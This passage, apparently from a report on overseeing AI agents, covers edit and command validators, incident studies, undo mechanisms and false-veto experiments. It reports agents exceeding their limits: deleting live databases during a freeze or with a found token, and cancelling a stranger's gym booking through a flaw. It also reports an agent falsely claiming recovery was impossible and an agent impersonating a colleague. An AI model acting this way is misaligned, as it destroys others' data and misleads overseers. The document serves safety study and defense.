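The monitors described so far rely on a model's judgement, but ordinary software can catch some errors in advance with fewer resources. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied checks that confirm whether an action can be carried out as written before it takes effect. These checks are most useful against silent failures, in which an agent changes the wrong thing and receives no error message.

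An agent might read a file and decide to replace lines 40 to 52. If someone adds a line near the top before the edit arrives, the agent will overwrite the wrong lines and report success. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 real Python files and deliberately changed the files in ways like this. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that used line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without warning. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced either found it or failed with an error, so the agent could try again.

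Althoubi's tool applies an edit only if it can match the quoted text to a single place in the file with enough confidence. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but its strictness also meant that it applied only about 51% of single edits on files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

A veto has little chance of working here, even if the damage is easy to undo. Version control can restore a corrupted file perfectly, but only after someone notices the corruption. In the cost model, *r* is close to one and *b* may be close to zero. Automatic tests might not catch the corruption, since they may not cover the part of the program that the agent damaged.

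Althoubi also built a check for shell commands, which tests whether a command has valid syntax, whether the program exists and whether it accepts the options the agent used. In a test of 9,930 commands, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly classed 10% of the valid ones as invalid. Every false alarm came from the options, because the check relies on help pages that it cannot always interpret correctly. When it ignored the most ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7% and it still caught as many invalid commands. Each check took about 2.6 milliseconds once the software had read the help pages.

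False alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms in ordinary use, because four-fifths of the commands in the test were invalid. If only 20 in 1,000 commands were invalid, the improved check would catch about 19 of them and raise false alarms on about 69 valid ones. Althoubi therefore proposes blocking a command only when its syntax is wrong or the program does not exist. Those checks produced no false alarms and caught half of the errors. A doubtful option would produce a warning without stopping the command, so the software for commands is more permissive in doubtful cases than the tool for edits.

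Althoubi created the invalid commands and shifted files artificially. The study included only 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, all valid, so it does not establish how often agents make these mistakes. The checks also cannot detect a harmful action that is written correctly. With valid syntax and options, the command to delete the old branches would pass even if one of them held a colleague's unfinished work.

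## Incident reports and the limits of undoing

If a harmful command gets past both the overseer and the monitor, the loss depends on how much of the damage people can repair. The experiments with people supervising agents could not measure this because they caused no real damage. Incident reports describe real losses and what people recovered.

### Damaged files in 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to users' files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent act without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of these reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness.

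User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically. In 31, including six of those 80, the permission prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

A knowledgeable approver could have caught some of the other errors. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because an unquoted tilde stands for that directory in a shell command. Only an approver who knew this could have spotted the mistake before the command ran.

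The software around the model contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, about twice as many as user review did. In 77 of these, a restriction on the agent's built-in tools did not cover shell commands, so an agent that could not delete a file with those tools could still delete it through the shell. A rule that requires approval for deletions therefore protects files only against the deletion methods it covers.

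Among the reports that made clear whether the victim could recover, 31% described an easy recovery, 29% described a recovery that took substantial effort, and 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, because people report accidents rather than routine edits.

The 40% probably overstates how often accidents cause permanent loss, since few people post about a file they restored within a minute. Harm that nobody noticed is also missing, apart from a few cases that security researchers found. When an approver refuses a dangerous command, there is usually no incident to report, so a collection like this cannot show how much harm approval prevented.

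The reports also can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions with and without it produced the 290 reports. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, and about a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, but the two figures describe different users. If they described the same users, automatic approval would be barely over-represented among the reports.

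### A database that the agent said was gone

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from written requests. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes.

The agent had run the command "npm run db:push", according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin's written rules required the agent to display every proposed change and get explicit permission, but nothing stopped it from running the command without asking.

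If the agent had asked, an approver would have seen a short command with no mention of deletion. "npm run" starts a script stored in the project, so the approver would have had to open that script to learn what it would do to the records. But the approver could have refused the command without knowing this, because it evidently affected a database and the freeze ruled out all changes.

A reviewer would easily have noticed the missing records, but might not have recovered them if they had believed the agent. It wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no backups existed. He later found that the rollback worked. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which already listed database changes among the things a rollback covered. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim like the agent's.

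Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced a planning-only mode and an automatic separation between development and live databases. The separation is more dependable, because it limits what the agent can reach even if the user approves a bad command.

### A deletion with no grace period

An agent caused a similar loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, it was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy used for testing.

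PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. In Railway's version of events, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and used it to send a "volumeDelete" request. An approver would have seen that the request deleted a storage volume. But the request identified the volume only by a string of characters, so the approver would have had to look it up to learn that it held live data.

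A later reviewer had less chance to help than if the agent had used Railway's dashboard, which gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. The agent used the API, the interface through which programs send requests to Railway, so the deletion took effect immediately. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was permanent.

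Railway nevertheless recovered PocketOS's data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. But restoring the database did not undo all the harm. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct months of booking records by hand. Those customers had not chosen to use the agent and could not have vetoed what it did.

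### Another person's place in the queue

*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026), published by ABC News in Australia on 10 August 2026, describes a smaller loss that nobody seems to have repaired. A man named Andrew asked the agent OpenClaw, running Claude, to book him a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book classes months earlier than the gym allowed.

Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent tested the booking system, found that it could cancel other people's reservations, and removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. The agent told him what it had done, but when he asked it to undo the change, it said it could not put the person back on the list.

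Andrew would probably have approved a plan from the agent to find out whether he could move up, since he had asked that question himself. A prompt to approve the exact action would have been more useful, provided it showed whose reservation the agent was about to cancel. Andrew could then have refused without any technical knowledge.

As a reviewer, he learned of the error at once and objected. In the terms of the cost model, *b* was one but *r* was zero, at least through the agent. The gym's staff might have been able to correct the list, but only if someone told them before the class. The flaw let the agent remove a stranger from the list but not add one, so an agent's ability to take an action doesn't show that it can reverse it.

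Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to have a human review, approve and monitor agents' actions, particularly when other users or outside services may be involved. It also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, although booking a gym class would have seemed low-risk.

### Snapshots, staged changes and compensation

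Patil and colleagues' argument for checking the results of an AI's actions instead of its proposals depends on being able to undo those actions. Developers can make this possible in several ways.

A snapshot is a saved copy of an earlier state. It is simple to use, but it restores only what it covers, and it can remove good changes along with bad ones. If a shop restores its database to its nine o'clock state, it loses the orders customers placed at ten. A snapshot may also cover less than users expect. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring a live database is a separate procedure. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for live databases on the company's Core plan, so an error discovered on the eighth day may be permanent.

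Staging holds back an action's effects until someone approves them. For example, Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows them together before they take effect. By contrast, its 48-hour delay on deletions is a veto window.

A compensating action offsets an effect that has already happened, as when a shop refunds a mistaken charge. The refund returns the money but does not erase the charge, and the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime.

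Zhong and colleagues combined the first two methods in YoloFS, an experimental filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files). When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own version and can continue working. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can go back if the list looks wrong. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can make them permanent.

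Restoring a snapshot cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks for the user's approval before a command opens a file in a protected location, and refuses access if nobody answers. The prompt names the file, such as the user's private login key, so the user does not have to work out which files a long command will open. For changes to files, YoloFS relies on review afterwards.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on eleven tasks in which an ordinary command had a destructive side effect. In one, a program meant to check code for mistakes deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten of the tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

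This is some of the most direct evidence that errors can be easier to detect from results than to predict from commands, although the agent was overseeing itself. The same model that had run the commands without objection identified most of the damage from a list of changed files. But the errors were conspicuous, and the projects had at most 41 lines of code. In a large project, a legitimate command may change hundreds of files, and two wrong deletions would be harder to spot.

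In the remaining three tasks, the agent considered the damage normal. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of deployment. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them. The test does not show how many users would have done so, because a program answered the prompts in place of people.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and it completed nearly all the tasks either way. The difference may be smaller in ordinary use because the researchers told the agents to use shell commands, which Claude Code usually asks permission to run, even when its built-in tools would have worked.

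### Why a restored agent may repeat the error

Restoring files does not correct the decision that damaged them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines this problem in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. An AI model read each run and judged where the error began and what could have corrected it. The model judged that returning the agents to their own earlier state would have corrected the error in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after being returned to that state.

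The error typically began about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, yet no response removed the faulty information. A reviewer who rolls an agent back should therefore tell it what went wrong, or it may reach the same decision from the same evidence. These percentages come from a model's judgements of failed runs, so they do not show how often agents recover.

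A restored agent can also repeat actions that already succeeded. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, fails at the next step and returns to a snapshot from before the payment. The supplier still has the money, but the agent no longer has the payment in its memory and may pay again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same identifying key to every attempt, so the bank can ignore duplicates. A language model rewrites the request each time, and a small difference in wording or content may produce a different key.

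Effects outside the agent have to be repaired separately. In one simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the waiting, but the account would have kept the wrong name and the recipient would still have had a puzzling message.

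### Messages, disclosures and other people's losses

An email program can delay sending for a minute and let the user cancel, but once the message is sent, the sender no longer controls every copy. A correction may help if the recipient has not yet acted on the message, but if the recipient has already cancelled a flight because of it, the sender would also have to deal with the airline.

Developers could stage messages for longer, as they do with file changes. This works for a newsletter, but not when the agent needs a reply to continue. While a booking request is staged, for example, the agent cannot find out whether the hotel has a room, so it must either wait for approval or act on a guess, and later steps may depend on that guess.

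The harm from disclosed data depends partly on what the data was. If an agent publishes a password, the owner can change it so the leaked one no longer works. There is no similar fix for a leaked medical diagnosis or business plan. Even changing a password does nothing about what an intruder has already taken.

Losses to other people are even harder to undo, because the person who can reverse the agent's action may not know about them. Andrew knew that someone had lost a place on the waiting list only because the agent told him. If he had been satisfied with moving up to third, he would have had no reason to object, and the person who lost the place had no access to the agent.

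### When the veto is the mistake

In the cost model, a mistaken veto wastes $10 of work, but it can cost much more if the agent responds by damaging something that was correct. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. An agent wrongly told that it made a mistake can do the same.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with 365 tasks. In each, the agent had either just completed correct work or taken it over with records that supported it. A message or project file then falsely blamed the work for a later problem, and the agent could not reach the system containing the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The best response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

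In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error and asked the agent to fix the problem. No replacement certificate was available, so removing the existing one would cut off secure connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but removed the certificate anyway. Three other models kept it and asked for the provider to check it.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which the agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited evidence that supported the work.

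Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different harnesses:

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule to present new, checkable evidence before reversing verified work | 13.2% |
| A gate that blocks irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
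| The same gate, active only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

The written rule did nearly as well as the gates. This is surprising because agents often ignored written instructions in the 290 reports, but those reports include only cases in which instructions failed. An advantage of the gates is that they can stop an agent that has already accepted the blame, in effect requiring approval before it makes the correction.

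A cautious reviewer may need such a safeguard often. In the earlier example from signal detection theory, the best policy for a reviewer of 1,000 actions was to accept about 158 false alarms to catch 17 harmful actions. If an agent damaged correct work after 41.9% of those false alarms, it would introduce about 66 new errors. With the gate on irreversible actions, it would introduce about 19. Real objections may be less misleading than those in the experiment, which the researchers designed so that the agent could not check them.

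Every accusation in the experiment was false, so an agent that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues did not test how often the safeguards would obstruct a justified correction. The option to confirm again is also weaker in practice if the person confirming made the mistaken accusation.

The accusations also left the agent to choose the remedy. With a veto, a reviewer who suspects a bad change can restore the earlier version directly. YoloFS keeps the versions that a rollback abandons. If the rollback was a mistake, the agent can return to them until the user commits or discards the session.
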